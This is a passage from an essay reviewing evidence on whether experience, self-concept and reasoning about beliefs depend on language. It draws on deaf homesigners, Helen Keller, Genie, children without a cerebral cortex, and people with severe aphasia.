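The main argument for dependence assumes that nobody can think about mental states without language. Psychologists usually use a false-belief task to test whether someone can think about beliefs. In the original version, from 1983, a boy called Maxi puts chocolate in a cupboard and leaves, and his mother moves it to another cupboard. The child being tested has to say where Maxi will look for it. According to Begby, none of the three-year-olds reliably gave the right answer, compared with 57 per cent of children aged four to six and 86 per cent of those aged six to nine.

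Many deaf children with hearing parents pass false-belief tests much later than hearing children do. In 1995 Peterson and Siegal reported that 65 per cent of a group aged 8 to 13 failed a simple version, although their intelligence was normal. Deaf children who learn to sign from birth do about as well as hearing children, so deafness itself is not the cause.

#### A new language in Nicaragua

Until the late 1970s Nicaragua had no schools for the deaf, and most deaf children there had no language. In 1977 the authorities began taking deaf children to a school in Managua, where teachers tried to teach them Spanish through lip-reading and finger-spelling. This did not work, but the children created their own language, Nicaraguan Sign Language, in the playground. Later pupils learned it from the older ones and extended it. Signs for mental states such as knowing and believing appeared fairly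 late, and many older signers never picked them up.

Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas saw that they could use this history to separate the effects of language from those of social experience. The first generation of signers had more years of dealing with people than the second, but fewer signs for mental states. For *Language promotes false-belief understanding* (2009), they followed adults and adolescents from the community for two years. They counted the mental-state signs that participants used when describing videos of people who wanted or believed something, and gave them a false-belief task made of pictures. In the task, as Scientific American describes it, two boys put a toy under a bed, one of them leaves, and the other moves it. The participant then has to complete the story.

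Adults who had learned the early form of the language used few signs for mental states and failed the task, despite about 25 years of social experience. Over the two years, those whose language developed also became better at reasoning about false beliefs. Pyers and Senghas concluded that people need to learn language, as well as live among others, to develop a mature understanding of minds.

Words for mental states might help because they let people describe a belief that differs from the facts. "Maxi thinks the chocolate is in the first cupboard" can be true when the chocolate is somewhere else. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* reports that deaf children's vocabulary and their understanding of sentences with this structure predicted how well they did on false-belief tasks, even those designed to use very few words.

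Learning to sign early also seems to matter. Morgan and Kegl (2006) tested 22 deaf Nicaraguans aged 7 to 39 and found that those who had access to sign language by age ten did better on a false-belief task and said more about characters' thoughts when retelling a cartoon. Begby notes that late learners may still do badly after becoming as fluent as their peers.

#### Adults who had never learned to sign

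All of these people knew a sign language when researchers tested them. Gagne and Coppola tested four Nicaraguan homesigners aged 26 to 35 who had never learned one. They compared the homesigners with six first-generation signers and eight hearing Spanish speakers. They included the Spanish speakers, who had little or no schooling, to check whether education rather than language explained the results.

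Several tasks concerned what people see. The experimenter put two pictures back to back, such as a cat and a cap, and asked participants which picture they could see and which the experimenter could see. Everyone answered correctly. Participants also had to choose the picture that showed how a mug or a toy truck looked from the experimenter's side. The homesigners did about as well as the others, although one homesigner and one Spanish speaker often chose their own view. In another task, the experimenter took an instant photograph of a toy duck, laid the photograph face down and replaced the duck with a truck. Everyone knew that the photograph showed the duck.

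In the first false-belief task, the experimenter began by fooling the participants. They chose from three plates of cookies, picked the one that seemed best because it held four, and discovered that those four were ceramic. A newcomer then arrived, and the participants could win money by predicting which plate the newcomer would choose. In the second task, a matchbox contained a key, and participants had to predict whether a newcomer would pair the box with something to light or with a lock.

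| Task | Homesigners | First-generation signers | Spanish speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say which picture the experimenter sees | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 8 of 8 |
| Say what the hidden photograph shows | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 7 of 7 |
| Predict that the newcomer will choose the fake cookies | 0 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 4 of 8 |
| Predict that the newcomer will expect matches | 0 of 4 | 1 of 6 | 3 of 8 |

The homesigners always predicted what someone who knew the truth would do, so they had not forgotten what happened or guessed at random. But there were only four of them, so their failure could be partly bad luck. Seven of the 18 participants passed the cookie task. If homesigners were as likely to pass as anyone else, there would be about an 11 per cent chance that none of the seven was a homesigner.

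Half of the Spanish speakers failed the cookie task, even though they had spoken a language all their lives. We would not conclude from this that these adults, most of them farm workers, were not conscious or had no idea of themselves, so we should not conclude it about homesigners who made the same mistake.

Deaf people may also fail for a reason unrelated to their understanding of minds. Hearing people often know things that deaf people have had no chance to find out, such as who is coming down the hall. Gagne and Coppola acknowledge that this could lead deaf participants to overestimate what a hearing person knows.

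The effect of learning mental-state signs is also uncertain. Five of the first-generation signers had taken the cookie and matchbox tests about ten years earlier and had not improved since, whereas Pyers and Senghas saw improvement on their picture task within two years. Gagne and Coppola suggest that the first generation still had too few signs for mental states, and that people who learn an established sign language late have a better chance of catching up.

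These tests provide less evidence about whether homesigners can think about their own beliefs. When the experimenter offered the plates again, everyone chose the one with two real cookies. Gagne and Coppola take this to show that participants understood that their earlier belief had been false. However, to choose correctly, a participant needed to know only that the other cookies were ceramic. Asking participants what they had thought at first would be a better test, but that is hard to ask someone who has no sign for "think".

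#### Everyday communication as evidence

Begby argues that psychologists trust false-belief tasks too much and ignore how deaf people behave outside them. Homesigners get someone's attention before they gesture, and if the other person looks puzzled, they repeat the gesture or change it. They use a small set of stable gestures that their families can recognise. This behaviour seems to require some idea of what the other person knows. Begby also worries that describing these people as socially impaired will stigmatise them.

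This is good evidence that homesigners understand more about minds than their scores suggest, but it does not show that they understand false beliefs. Someone can get another person's attention by knowing what that person can see, and Gagne and Coppola found that homesigners know this. Repeating a gesture requires noticing that it has not worked, but neither behavior requires understanding that somebody believes something untrue. A better everyday test would be whether homesigners lie, play tricks or correct people's mistakes, since these usually depend on what someone else wrongly believes.

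### Memories of thinking without words

James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), quotes the recollections of Melville Ballard, a deaf teacher in Washington. Ballard lost his hearing in infancy and communicated with his family by gestures, mostly about daily life at home. He did not begin to learn written language until he went to school at nearly eleven. He remembered that two or three years earlier, while riding through the countryside with his father, he had begun to ask himself how the world came into being. On one ride he saw a large old tree stump and wondered whether the first man could have risen out of it. He rejected the idea because the stump was only the remains of a tree that had grown out of the ground.

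Two years later James published the recollections of another deaf man, Theophilus d'Estrella, who started school in California at about nine. As a boy in San Francisco, d'Estrella had believed that a great strong man lived behind the hills, threw the sun into the sky every morning and caught it every evening. He also remembered stealing money and coming to feel that it was wrong. James thought such cases showed that people can reason with visual and other images instead of words.

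In *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein wants to ask Ballard whether he is sure that he translated his wordless thought into words correctly. We can compare a translation from German with the original, but Ballard could compare his English sentence only with his memory, which may have been a memory of the sentence itself. Wittgenstein says that he does not know what we can conclude from such recollections about the person's past, and he does not claim that Ballard's memory deceived him.

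The objection is stronger against some of Ballard's memories than others. It is hard to say what it would be like to wonder, without words, how the world came into being. As a boy he may have felt only a vague puzzlement, which he later expressed as a question he had learned at school. The thought about the stump is easier to accept, because he could have pictured each step. He could see the stump, he knew what whole trees looked like, and he had seen small ones coming up out of the ground.

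The strangeness of d'Estrella's memories is another reason to trust them. An educated adult who unknowingly invented childhood thoughts would probably come up with sensible or familiar ones, and no school would have taught d'Estrella that a man behind the hills was playing catch with the sun. But he could have embellished a simpler idea over the years, and nineteenth-century teachers often asked deaf pupils whether they had thought about God before their education, which would have encouraged interesting answers.

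Wittgenstein's objection is about what Ballard thought, and it gives us little reason to doubt that Ballard experienced those rides. He remembered them as delightful, and it would be strange if he had felt nothing at the time and acquired the pleasure only after learning to read.

### What Helen Keller remembered

Helen Keller gave a very different account. In *The World I Live In* (1908), she says that before her teacher came, "I did not know that I am." She describes a time of nothingness in which she didn't think or will anything and had no sense of past or future, but she also says that she felt anger, satisfaction and desire. Even if we take her literally, she denies that she had a self-concept but not that she had experiences.

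Keller had begun to speak before an illness at 19 months left her deaf and blind. According to her autobiography, *The Story of My Life* (1903), she kept using a version of the word "water" after the illness. She also invented signs. To ask for bread, she mimed cutting and buttering slices, and to ask for ice cream, she mimed turning the handle of a freezer and shivered. Anne Sullivan began teaching her to spell words into the hand in 1887, when Keller was six.

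The autobiography, written five years before *The World I Live In*, also conflicts with it. In the autobiography, Keller says she knew she was different from other people before Sullivan came. She had noticed that they talked with their mouths instead of using signs. She used to stand between two people who were talking, touch their lips and move her own, and when nothing happened she got so angry that she kicked and screamed. If she knew that other people could do something she could not, she already had a self-concept.

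Other people's observations also count against Keller's later account, because her behaviour does not look like that of a child without a will. She once locked her mother in the pantry and sat outside, laughing as she felt the pounding on the door. Soon after Sullivan arrived, Keller locked her in a room and hid the key, and Keller's father had to get Sullivan out through the window with a ladder.

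If Keller had no self-concept before she learned language, she could not have noticed then that she lacked one. As an adult, she could only infer this from remembering no thoughts about herself. She may have had such thoughts and forgotten them, as most people forget nearly everything they thought at the age of five. Learning language may also have changed her life so much that what came before seemed like nothing in comparison, much as Ildefonso called his earlier life dark.

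Even if the later account is right, we could not attribute the difference between Keller and Ballard to language. Both had gestures, and Keller had known some words. But Ballard could watch his family, the countryside and the sky, while Keller could neither see nor hear, so she had far fewer chances to compare herself with other people.

### Genie

In 1970 the authorities in Los Angeles found a 13-year-old girl, known as Genie, whose father had kept her in a room since she was about 20 months old. He tied her to a child's toilet seat for much of the day and beat her when she made a noise. She understood only a few words when she was found, although she may have begun to learn language before he confined her.

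Genie learned many words over the following years, but her grammar remained very limited. The linguist Susan Curtiss, who worked with her and published a book about her in 1977, found that she confused "I" and "you". She would say "Mama love you" while pointing to herself. The gesture shows that she knew who was loved and had chosen the wrong word, as Naima did when she called herself "you". Genie's pronoun errors are therefore weak evidence that she confused herself with other people.

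After she had learned some words, she also talked about her father's violence: "Father hit arm. Big wood. Genie cry." If she was remembering the beatings, she had stored events from a time when she had almost no language, and could later recognise herself as the person in them. But the adults around her knew what had happened and may have talked about it in front of her.

We cannot tell from Genie's case what a lack of language does on its own, because she had also lived without enough food, play, affection or things to look at. Researchers disagreed about whether she had been intellectually disabled from birth, and recordings of her brain activity during sleep were unusual. If she had shown no sign of a self-concept, any of these could have been the reason. Deaf people who grew up in ordinary families are much better evidence, even though Genie had less language than most of them.

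### Children born without most of the cortex

Children with hydranencephaly lost most of their cerebral cortex before birth, usually because of something like a stroke in the womb, and have fluid in its place. Because the cortex includes the areas that support language, most of these children understand few words, if any. If they have experiences, then experience does not require language or most of the brain tissue that language normally depends on.

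The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker argues that children born with little or no cerebral cortex are conscious (*Consciousness without a cerebral cortex*, 2007). He spent a week with five families and saw the children smile, laugh, cry and turn towards sounds. Familiar adults could build up a game until a child went from smiling to giggling to great excitement. Some children kicked hanging trinkets to make a noise, or used switches to turn on favourite toys. The neurologist Alan Shewmon and colleagues had earlier examined four such children at home and judged all four conscious.

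Merker's argument goes roughly as follows:

1. These children respond to their surroundings with suitable movements and emotions.
2. The remaining pieces of cortex probably do not explain this. Some visual cortex often survives and auditory cortex hardly ever does, yet the children usually hear much better than they see.
3. The upper brainstem is largely intact. It brings together information about where things are, what the body needs and what to do next.
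4. Bringing these together is the basic function of consciousness, so a child whose brainstem does it is conscious.

The first three steps are fairly convincing, though four children and a week of observation are little evidence. Aleman and Merker later surveyed 108 people caring for such children (*Consciousness without cortex*, 2014).

| Question about the child | Answered yes |
|---|---|
| Feels pain | 96 per cent |
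| Recognises certain voices | 88 per cent |
| Responds to own name | 66 per cent |
| Understands any specific words | 34 per cent |
| Shows awareness of own body | 24 per cent |
| Uses any words meaningfully | 14 per cent |
| Has ever turned to, touched or rubbed a part that hurt | 9 per cent |

The carers came from a support group and a website for families, so they might be expected to read too much into a child's behaviour. Aleman and Merker reply that many of them gave discouraging answers. For example, almost all the carers were sure that the child felt pain, yet hardly any said they had seen the child touch a sore place. This is a fair defence of their reports of what the children do, but carers have no special way of knowing whether a child who cries feels anything.

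Carers of ticklish children tried tickling them with the child's own hand. Of the 45 who compared this with ordinary tickling, 78 per cent said that the child reacted differently. Similarly, newborns turned more to an experimenter's finger than to their own hand. The ticklish children may be able to distinguish their own touch from someone else's, which would be evidence of minimal self-awareness, but they may also have reacted differently because a limp hand tickles less effectively.

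The main objection to Merker's argument concerns its last step. In *Phenomenal Consciousness without Cerebral Cortex*, on The Brains Blog, the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini accepts that the children are awake, respond to things and express preferences, but asks whether they experience anything. Philosophers who think the monkey Helen walked round obstacles without conscious sight will have the same question. Piccinini suggests checking whether the children's sleep has phases like other people's dreaming and dreamless sleep. That would not settle much, because the brainstem helps to produce these phases and might do so in a child who has no dreams.

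Merker also points out that the children have absence seizures, in which they stare blankly for a few seconds or minutes and then "come back". In other people, such seizures interrupt consciousness. Of the carers who answered, 60 per cent had seen such episodes. So the children's normal state differs from their state during a seizure, but perhaps only in how responsive they are.

*Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* rejects Merker's view of the brainstem and defends the more common view that human experience requires the cortex. It argues that experiments that remove the superior colliculus, a part of the midbrain central to Merker's theory, count against him. In a commentary published with Merker's article, Francisco Aboitiz and colleagues take a middle position. They think the midbrain could support a simple "preattentive" consciousness, related to alertness and shifts of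 attention, but find it hard to imagine a conscious process without identifiable objects in it.

The philosopher Smith concludes that the children have experiences, because they react differently to carers and strangers, but lack the usual ability to use those experiences in thought. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* says this conclusion has received little attention. If Smith is right, the children have phenomenal consciousness with hardly any of the abilities that language might provide. But people can recognise a voice unconsciously, so Smith's argument needs the same assumption as Merker's.

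Even if Merker's critics are right, that would not show that experience depends on language. They think these children lack experience because they lack a cortex, which homesigners have.

### Experience, self-concept and thoughts about beliefs

The evidence that people without a conventional language have experiences is about as good as it is for anyone who cannot speak. The homesigners told the experimenter what they saw, and gave a different answer when she asked what she herself saw. It would be arbitrary to reject these reports of perception because the gestures were homemade. The claim that experience depends on learning a language from others is therefore very implausible. Anyone who argues that a rudimentary home sign is enough to make a person conscious would have to explain why infants, who have not invented even that, show so many of the same markers of consciousness as adults.

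There is also good evidence that people can acquire a self-concept without a conventional language. Homesigners distinguish their own view of a mug from somebody else's, and Ildefonso's friends told stories about their own lives. It is less clear whether they could have done this without any signs, because the ability to invent gestures and the ability to think about oneself may help each other develop, and nobody in these studies had only one of them.

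Language seems to make the most difference to thinking about beliefs. People with fewer signs for mental states did worse on tests of predicting other people's mistakes, and some improved as their language did. But these tests concern other people's beliefs, and a person who fails them may still know that he is in pain.

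## Awareness and thought in severe aphasia

People with severe aphasia have usually used a language for decades before losing it to a stroke or another brain injury. Their cases test constitutive dependence, which implies that a person who lost all language would stop having experiences until some of it came back.

People with severe aphasia often recognise their relatives, find their way around, carry out plans and get frustrated when nobody understands them. Aubinet and colleagues, who think language may contribute to consciousness, accept that people with aphasia generally remain conscious. It is less clear how much language the patients in the best-known studies had lost, and how well people can think without it.

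### Types of aphasia

Many patients do not fit neatly into one type of aphasia, and a patient's type can change during recovery.

| Type | Speech | Understanding | When it is severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomic | Fluent, but words often fail to come | Largely normal | The person cannot name ordinary objects and talks around them |
| Conduction | Fluent, with wrong sounds, especially when repeating | Fairly good | Many words come out garbled |
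| Broca's | Slow and sparse, with little grammar | Fairly good for words and simple sentences | The person says almost nothing and cannot follow grammar |
| Wernicke's | Fluent, with wrong or invented words | Poor | Speech is jargon, and the person misunderstands single words |
| Transcortical sensory | Similar to Wernicke's, but the person can repeat what others say | Poor | The person repeats sentences without understanding them |
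| Global | Little or none | Poor | Severe by definition |

In 1861 the surgeon Paul Broca described a patient called Leborgne, known as "Tan" because he could say only that syllable and a few swear words. According to *Jackson's Parrot*, Leborgne's intelligence seemed unimpaired.

"Severe" aphasia can mean very different things. A person with severe Broca's aphasia may hardly speak but understand most words, while a person with severe Wernicke's aphasia may talk fluently but understand very few. Patients who no longer understand words provide the better test of whether consciousness depends on language, because a person who has lost only speech still has language.

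### Brother John

Lecours and Joanette (1980), in *Linguistic and Other Psychological Aspects of Paroxysmal Aphasia*, described a man who repeatedly lost his language for a few hours and could talk about it afterwards. The man, whom they called Brother John, was a 50-year-old French speaker who answered readers' letters for his religious order's magazine. For more than 25 years, he had had epileptic attacks that disrupted his language and, as far as the researchers could tell, almost nothing else. The long attacks came 12 to 15 times a year and lasted 1 to 11 hours.

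At the worst point of a long attack, he could say little or nothing and could not tell spoken or written French from a foreign language. His speech then returned as jargon full of invented words. Later his errors were mostly in the sounds of words, and finally he only had trouble finding words. Within hours he had gone through something like global, Wernicke's, conduction and anomic aphasia.

He remained conscious throughout as long as he resisted the drowsiness at the start. He knew that his language had gone and would come back, and he kept a small radio within reach to check whether he could understand it yet. Sometimes he wept over his isolation. He recognised people by their voices or footsteps even when he could not think of their names. To pass the time, he cut up cigarette boxes and built elaborate constructions from them, even when he understood very little of what people said.

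One attack was at its height when his train reached a small Swiss town he had never visited. He got off with his suitcases, showed his ticket and found a hotel, although he could not read the signs. The receptionist turned him away, so he went to another hotel, where he showed his medical bracelet and handed over his passport, pointing to the page the receptionist needed. Later, in the restaurant, he pointed to a line on the menu that he could not read but expected to be a main course. It was fish, which he particularly disliked. He ate some of the vegetables, went back to his room and slept. When he woke, he could talk again, and he went to explain himself to the receptionist.

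This account seems to come mainly from Brother John, so one could ask, as Wittgenstein did about Ballard, whether he put his experiences into words only later. But Brother John explained himself within hours, while Ballard was describing thoughts from his childhood. Lecours and Joanette also observed Brother John during other attacks over five years and found that he often remembered precisely what had happened.

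He could deceive people too. When he had to answer the phone during an attack, he kept saying "Allo!" louder and louder so that the caller would think the line was faulty. This attempt to hide his condition suggests that he had a self-concept and understood that other people can be mistaken. But he could still say "Allo", so this may not have happened at the worst point of an attack. About three hours into another attack, when his language was already recovering, he solved 11 of 12 written sums, including 13 × 21.

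Lecours and Joanette did not give Brother John the standard tests of recognition and gesture at the worst point, so the evidence about his abilities then comes from his spontaneous behaviour and his memories. The attacks also blocked his use of language without destroying his knowledge of it, so a defender of constitutive dependence could say that consciousness requires only that stored knowledge. But this claim is considerably weaker than the idea that people are conscious because they use language to think about themselves. If Brother John's memories of the worst hours are accurate, people can be conscious while unable to use language.

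### Koch's argument

In *Consciousness Doesn't Depend on Language*, the neuroscientist Christof Koch uses similar cases to argue against Macphail and others. He begins with Jill Bolte Taylor, a neuroanatomist who had a massive bleed in her left hemisphere at 37. For several hours she could not speak sensibly or understand other people. She later recalled seeing the world in images and wondering how to communicate. Koch himself objects that nobody else was there and that she reconstructed the events months and years later.

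His better example is a 47-year-old man whose doctors anaesthetised parts of his left hemisphere during a medical investigation. For about ten minutes the man could not name animals, describe pictures or answer simple yes-or-no questions. Immediately afterwards he wrote that his mind had seemed to work, except that he could not find words or they had turned into other words. He remembered seeing a picture of a tennis racket, gesturing as if holding one and explaining that he had just bought a racket, but he had actually said only "perkbull".

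The gesture shows that he recognised the racket at the time, so he did not invent the whole memory afterwards. His memory of what he said is much less reliable, but that does not affect Koch's argument. It is hard to see how he could have remembered the picture and his own frustration if he had experienced nothing for ten minutes.

Koch also cites split-brain patients. To stop epileptic seizures from spreading, surgeons sometimes cut the corpus callosum, a bundle of about 200 million nerve fibres connecting the two halves of the brain. Koch's *What Split-Brain Patients Reveal About Consciousness* describes how the biologist Roger Sperry tested such patients. Usually only the left hemisphere can speak. It receives information from the right hand, so patients can name a key held out of sight in that hand. They cannot name the key when it is in the left hand, because that information goes to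 the right hemisphere. Patients also cannot name an object that appears on the left side of their visual field, but they can pick it out from a tray with their left hand.

Koch concludes that each hemisphere has its own conscious mind, and that one of them is nearly mute. He describes a patient who tried to show on her fingers how many seizures she had had since her operation. Her right hand held up two fingers, and her left hand reached over and forced them down. After several attempts she held up three fingers on one hand and one on the other. She said that her left hand often did things on its own.

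Split-brain patients are weaker evidence than the man who said "perkbull" that consciousness does not need language, for three reasons. First, the right hemisphere has some language. Koch says it can read whole words and, in some patients, understand some grammar. Second, it might choose the correct object unconsciously, as people with blindsight do when they guess correctly. Third, researchers disagree about whether these patients have two minds. Mind Matters' *Neuroscientist* (2025) reports that the neurosurgeon Michael Egnor, who has performed the operation, thinks they have only one consciousness. If Egnor is right, the right hemisphere contributes to the experience of a person who can talk.

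Koch considers the reply that people need language to develop consciousness but not to keep it. He says this is difficult to test fully, because someone would have to raise a child in severe deprivation. He responds with cases of feral children, who grew up in near isolation or among animals and acquired very little language. In his view they still experienced the world, usually in a tragic and incomprehensible way. That is plausible, but someone who thinks consciousness needs language to develop would deny it, and Koch does not explain how we know it. Infants and homesigners provide better evidence, because researchers have tested them directly and most of them have not suffered such neglect.

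### Judging events without grammar

In *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics*, Ivanova, Mineroff and colleagues (2021) tested two men with global aphasia. S.A. had lost much of his language 22 years earlier, and P.R. had lost much of his 14 years earlier. Both had extensive damage to the left-hemisphere areas that normally process language.

The men looked at drawings of one person doing something to another. Some showed plausible events, such as a police officer arresting a criminal. Others reversed the roles, with the criminal arresting the officer. The men had to press one button for plausible events and another for implausible ones. Recognising the two people was not enough to do this, because both versions showed the same characters. In a separate task with the same drawings, the men had to decide whether a written sentence matched the picture.

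| Task | S.A. | P.R. | Healthy people of similar age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name pictures aloud | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 | Not reported |
| Match a spoken word to a picture | 60 of 66 | 61 of 66 | Not reported |
| Decide whether a sentence matches a picture | 60.8 per cent | 46.4 per cent | 98.3 per cent |
| Decide whether a pictured event is plausible | 91.0 per cent | 84.6 per cent | 95.7 per cent |

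Guessing would give about 50 per cent on the last two tasks. The men could see who was doing what to whom, but they could barely get this from a sentence, if at all. But P.R.'s score on the picture task was well below the healthy average, so losing language, or the brain damage that caused the loss, may have affected his thinking somewhat.

S.A. and P.R. still understood most single words, so they had not lost all their language. But if language is a system of words combined by grammar, they had lost an essential part of it. Yet they could understand a picture, compare it with what they knew about the world and indicate their judgement. It would be strange to accept a healthy person's button presses as reports of what that person saw but reject those of S.A. and P.R.

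Arithmetic can also survive the loss of grammar. In 2005 Rosemary Varley and colleagues reported that three men with large left-hemisphere lesions and severe grammatical problems could still do all the basic kinds of calculation. They could even solve problems with brackets, where one expression is inside another, much like a clause within a clause in a complicated sentence.

### A separate language network

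Brain imaging helps explain how people could lose so much language and still think. Ivanova's co-author Evelina Fedorenko argues that the brain has a language network largely separate from the systems it uses for other kinds of thinking. The network consists of areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, usually on the left. It responds to words and sentences whether people hear them, read them or see them signed. It does not respond in this way to mental arithmetic, music, computer code or tasks that require a lot of concentration.

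The exact position of the network varies between people, so Ivanova and colleagues located it separately in each of 21 healthy adults by finding the areas that responded more to sentences than to lists of nonsense words. Averaging many brains together can make two neighbouring areas with different functions look like one area that does both.

They then scanned the same adults during a task that involved judging whether events in sentences and drawings were plausible. The language network responded to the sentences and, less strongly, to the drawings. S.A. and P.R. did well on the drawings despite having lost most of this network, which shows that people don't need language to understand them. Without these two cases, one might have concluded from the scans that they do.

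This evidence supports Fedorenko's claim about thought, but it does not directly show whether someone can think about their own pains or feelings without the language network. Nobody asked S.A. and P.R. to judge their own mental states in this experiment.

### Patients who no longer understand words

Many people with aphasia do worse than S.A. and P.R. on tests of reasoning. Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015) argue in *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* that the famous cases of preserved thought are not good tests of whether reasoning depends on language. Those patients had mostly lost grammar, but they still understood words and may have kept some inner speech. Baldo and colleagues think people with severe Wernicke's aphasia would be a better test, because they can neither understand nor produce much meaningful language.

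In one experiment, 81 people who had had left-hemisphere strokes had to work out whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number. The examiner told them only whether each choice was correct and repeatedly changed the rule without warning. The 35 patients without aphasia completed an average of 4.4 out of 6 stages, compared with 2.6 for the 46 patients with aphasia. None of the seven patients with Wernicke's or transcortical sensory aphasia completed more than one stage. Patients who understood speech better also sorted better, but fluency and naming ability were not reliably related to performance.

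Most of the patients with poor comprehension completed one stage, so they probably understood the task. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that people who lose the ability to understand language also tend to have trouble with this kind of problem.

Baldo and colleagues made a less convincing comparison of 60 stroke patients' scores on three other tests, which required little or no language.

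| Task | 37 patients with aphasia | 23 patients without aphasia |
|---|---|---|
| Arrange pictures so that they tell a story | 34.8 per cent | 60.8 per cent |
| Find what is missing from a picture | 49.0 per cent | 68.5 per cent |
| Match photographs of faces | 81 per cent | 84 per cent |

After the researchers adjusted for age, education, time since the stroke and lesion size, only the difference in arranging pictures was statistically significant. They concluded that aphasia particularly affects reasoning. But the patients with aphasia also did considerably worse at finding missing parts, which requires less reasoning. Slightly more of them scored in the impaired range on that task (19 per cent) than on the story task (14 per cent). One person with Wernicke's aphasia scored 70 per cent on the story task, above the average for patients without aphasia.

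Experiments on healthy people, whose results brain damage cannot explain, also suggest that language helps with reasoning. Repeating nonsense syllables disrupts their performance on some reasoning tasks much more than tapping a rhythm does. Baldo and colleagues claim only that language supports difficult reasoning and explicitly deny that all thought depends on it.

Some patients may also have lost more than words. Gainotti (2021), in *Is There a Causal Link between the Left Lateralization of Language*, reviews experiments in which people with aphasia had trouble giving drawings of objects the right colours. People with right-hemisphere damage had more trouble simply matching colours. Gainotti's research group proposed that these conceptual problems go with losing the meanings of words rather than their sounds. If a stroke damages what someone knows about bananas, they might lose both the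 word "banana" and the knowledge that bananas are yellow. It would then be misleading to say that losing the word made them get the colour wrong.

### Lesion size

Large strokes are more likely to cause severe aphasia and to damage other abilities. In the comparison of three tasks, lesions averaged 136 cubic centimetres in the patients with aphasia and 32 in those without. Patients with aphasia might therefore reason badly because they have lost more of their brains, even if reasoning does not require language.

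Baldo and colleagues adjusted for lesion size, but this only partly solves the problem. Few patients without aphasia had lesions as large as those of the average patient with aphasia, so the adjustment depends heavily on assumptions about how lesion size affects performance. The location of the damage matters too. Baldo and colleagues acknowledge that the brain areas for language and reasoning could be separate but close together, so that one stroke often damages both.

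The researchers try to avoid the problem by also testing Chelsea, a woman who was born deaf and had no access to language until she got hearing aids at 32. Her brain scans were normal. Before she got the hearing aids, she did household chores and looked after younger siblings, and her family communicated with her through pointing, gestures and mime. She later learned many words but very little grammar.

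Chelsea did as well as most people at copying patterns with blocks and finding missing parts of pictures, but she was consistently bad at arranging pictures into a story. On a test of visual patterns, she solved every problem that only required completing a pattern but just 20 per cent of those that required working out how several things were related. Her parents had little schooling and did well on the tests, so a lack of schooling does not obviously explain her results. But Chelsea had no schooling before she was 32, and had missed much of what people learn through conversation. Her case supports the idea that language helps people learn to reason, but it cannot show that an adult who already reasons well needs language to continue.

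Patients with global aphasia also differ greatly. Van Mourik and colleagues gave 17 of them tests that required no speech and described three cognitive profiles. One group had almost normal abilities, another had particular trouble with attention and recognising sights and sounds, and the third had severe problems overall. Marinelli, Spaccavento and colleagues (2017), in *Different Cognitive Profiles of Patients with Severe Aphasia*, later found three groups among 189 patients.

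| Average accuracy | First group (65 patients) | Second group (75 patients) | Third group (49 patients) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 93 per cent | 82 per cent | 25 per cent |
| Recognising sights and sounds | About 80 per cent | 59 per cent | 33 per cent |
| Attention | About 80 per cent | 27 per cent | 7 per cent |
| Reasoning and planning | 61 per cent | 20 per cent | 7 per cent |

All of these patients had severe aphasia, so severe aphasia does not always destroy memory or reasoning. Van Mourik and colleagues found that patients' other abilities were unrelated to how well they understood speech. Marinelli and colleagues, with a much larger sample, found that the three groups differed in comprehension, reading and writing. But they had no measurements of lesion volume, so they could not tell whether patients in the third group had lost more language and more of their other abilities because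 they had larger lesions.

Low scores on reasoning tests do not suggest that these patients had no experiences. Someone who cannot work out a sorting rule can still see the cards. The patients with aphasia in Baldo's research matched faces about as well as other stroke patients, and even the most impaired patients in van Mourik's study expressed emotions with their faces.

### Understanding other people's beliefs

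If people need language to think about mental states, patients with severe aphasia should fail false-belief tasks. In 2000 Varley and Michael Siegal reported that a man with severe grammatical problems could still reason about causes and false beliefs. Baldo and colleagues point out that he needed training to understand the belief task, and that he might not have been able to follow the training if he had lost more language.

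In *Recursive Subsystems in Aphasia and Alzheimer's Disease*, Bánréti, Hoffmann and Vincze (2016) cite two further studies in which people with severe grammatical problems could work out what one person thinks another person thinks. But one of these patients, tested by Ian Apperly and colleagues, did very badly on the card-sorting test, so understanding beliefs and solving unfamiliar problems may depend on different abilities.

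Bánréti and colleagues showed photographs of everyday situations to three Hungarians with Broca's aphasia and asked questions such as what a person in the picture might be thinking. A normal answer would use a sentence like "She thinks that the shop is closed." The patients could not produce such sentences. Instead, they spoke as if they were the person in the picture, in short first-person sentences that were appropriate to the person's situation. In contrast, people with Alzheimer's disease usually produced the right kind of sentence, but the thoughts they attributed to the person were often irrelevant.

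The patients with Broca's aphasia seem to have understood other people's points of view without the grammar normally used to describe them. But they expressed that understanding in words, so their cases do not show that someone could have it with no language at all.

People with progressive aphasia have done much worse. Peristeri, Durrleman and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of mind deficits in non-fluent primary progressive aphasia*, tested 14 Greek speakers whose grammar was deteriorating from a degenerative brain disease. The participants watched short wordless videos and judged whether each ending made sense. In some videos the answer depended on whether a character had seen something change, and in others only on physical causes.

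The patients got 54.4 per cent of the belief questions right, little better than guessing between the two possible answers. Healthy people got 88.1 per cent right. On the questions about physical causes, the patients scored 86.4 per cent, almost the same as the healthy group's 88.0 per cent, so they evidently understood the task and could follow the videos.

Patients who were better at repeating sentences such as "The nurses said that the doctor's flight is delayed" also did better on the belief questions. How well they repeated other kinds of sentences of the same length did not predict their scores on those questions. Peristeri and colleagues suggest that understanding false beliefs and using sentences with one statement inside another may rely on a common ability. But patients with better working memory and attention did better too, and these abilities statistically accounted for about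 three-quarters of the link between grammar and understanding beliefs. A degenerative disease could damage all of these abilities together.

These patients still understood single words, so the loss of word meanings that Baldo and colleagues emphasise does not explain their difficulty. Their results also do not contradict the earlier cases, because if one person with little grammar can understand false beliefs, adults do not need intact grammar to do so. A low average in another group could mean that grammar helps, or that the disease also damaged something else.

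### Testing patients after a coma

Whether a patient can understand language matters in practice after a severe brain injury, because doctors often look for consciousness by asking patients to squeeze a hand, open their mouth or move a limb. Patients who open their eyes but show no conscious behaviour are diagnosed with unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, also called a vegetative state. Those who show some signs of consciousness are in a minimally conscious state.

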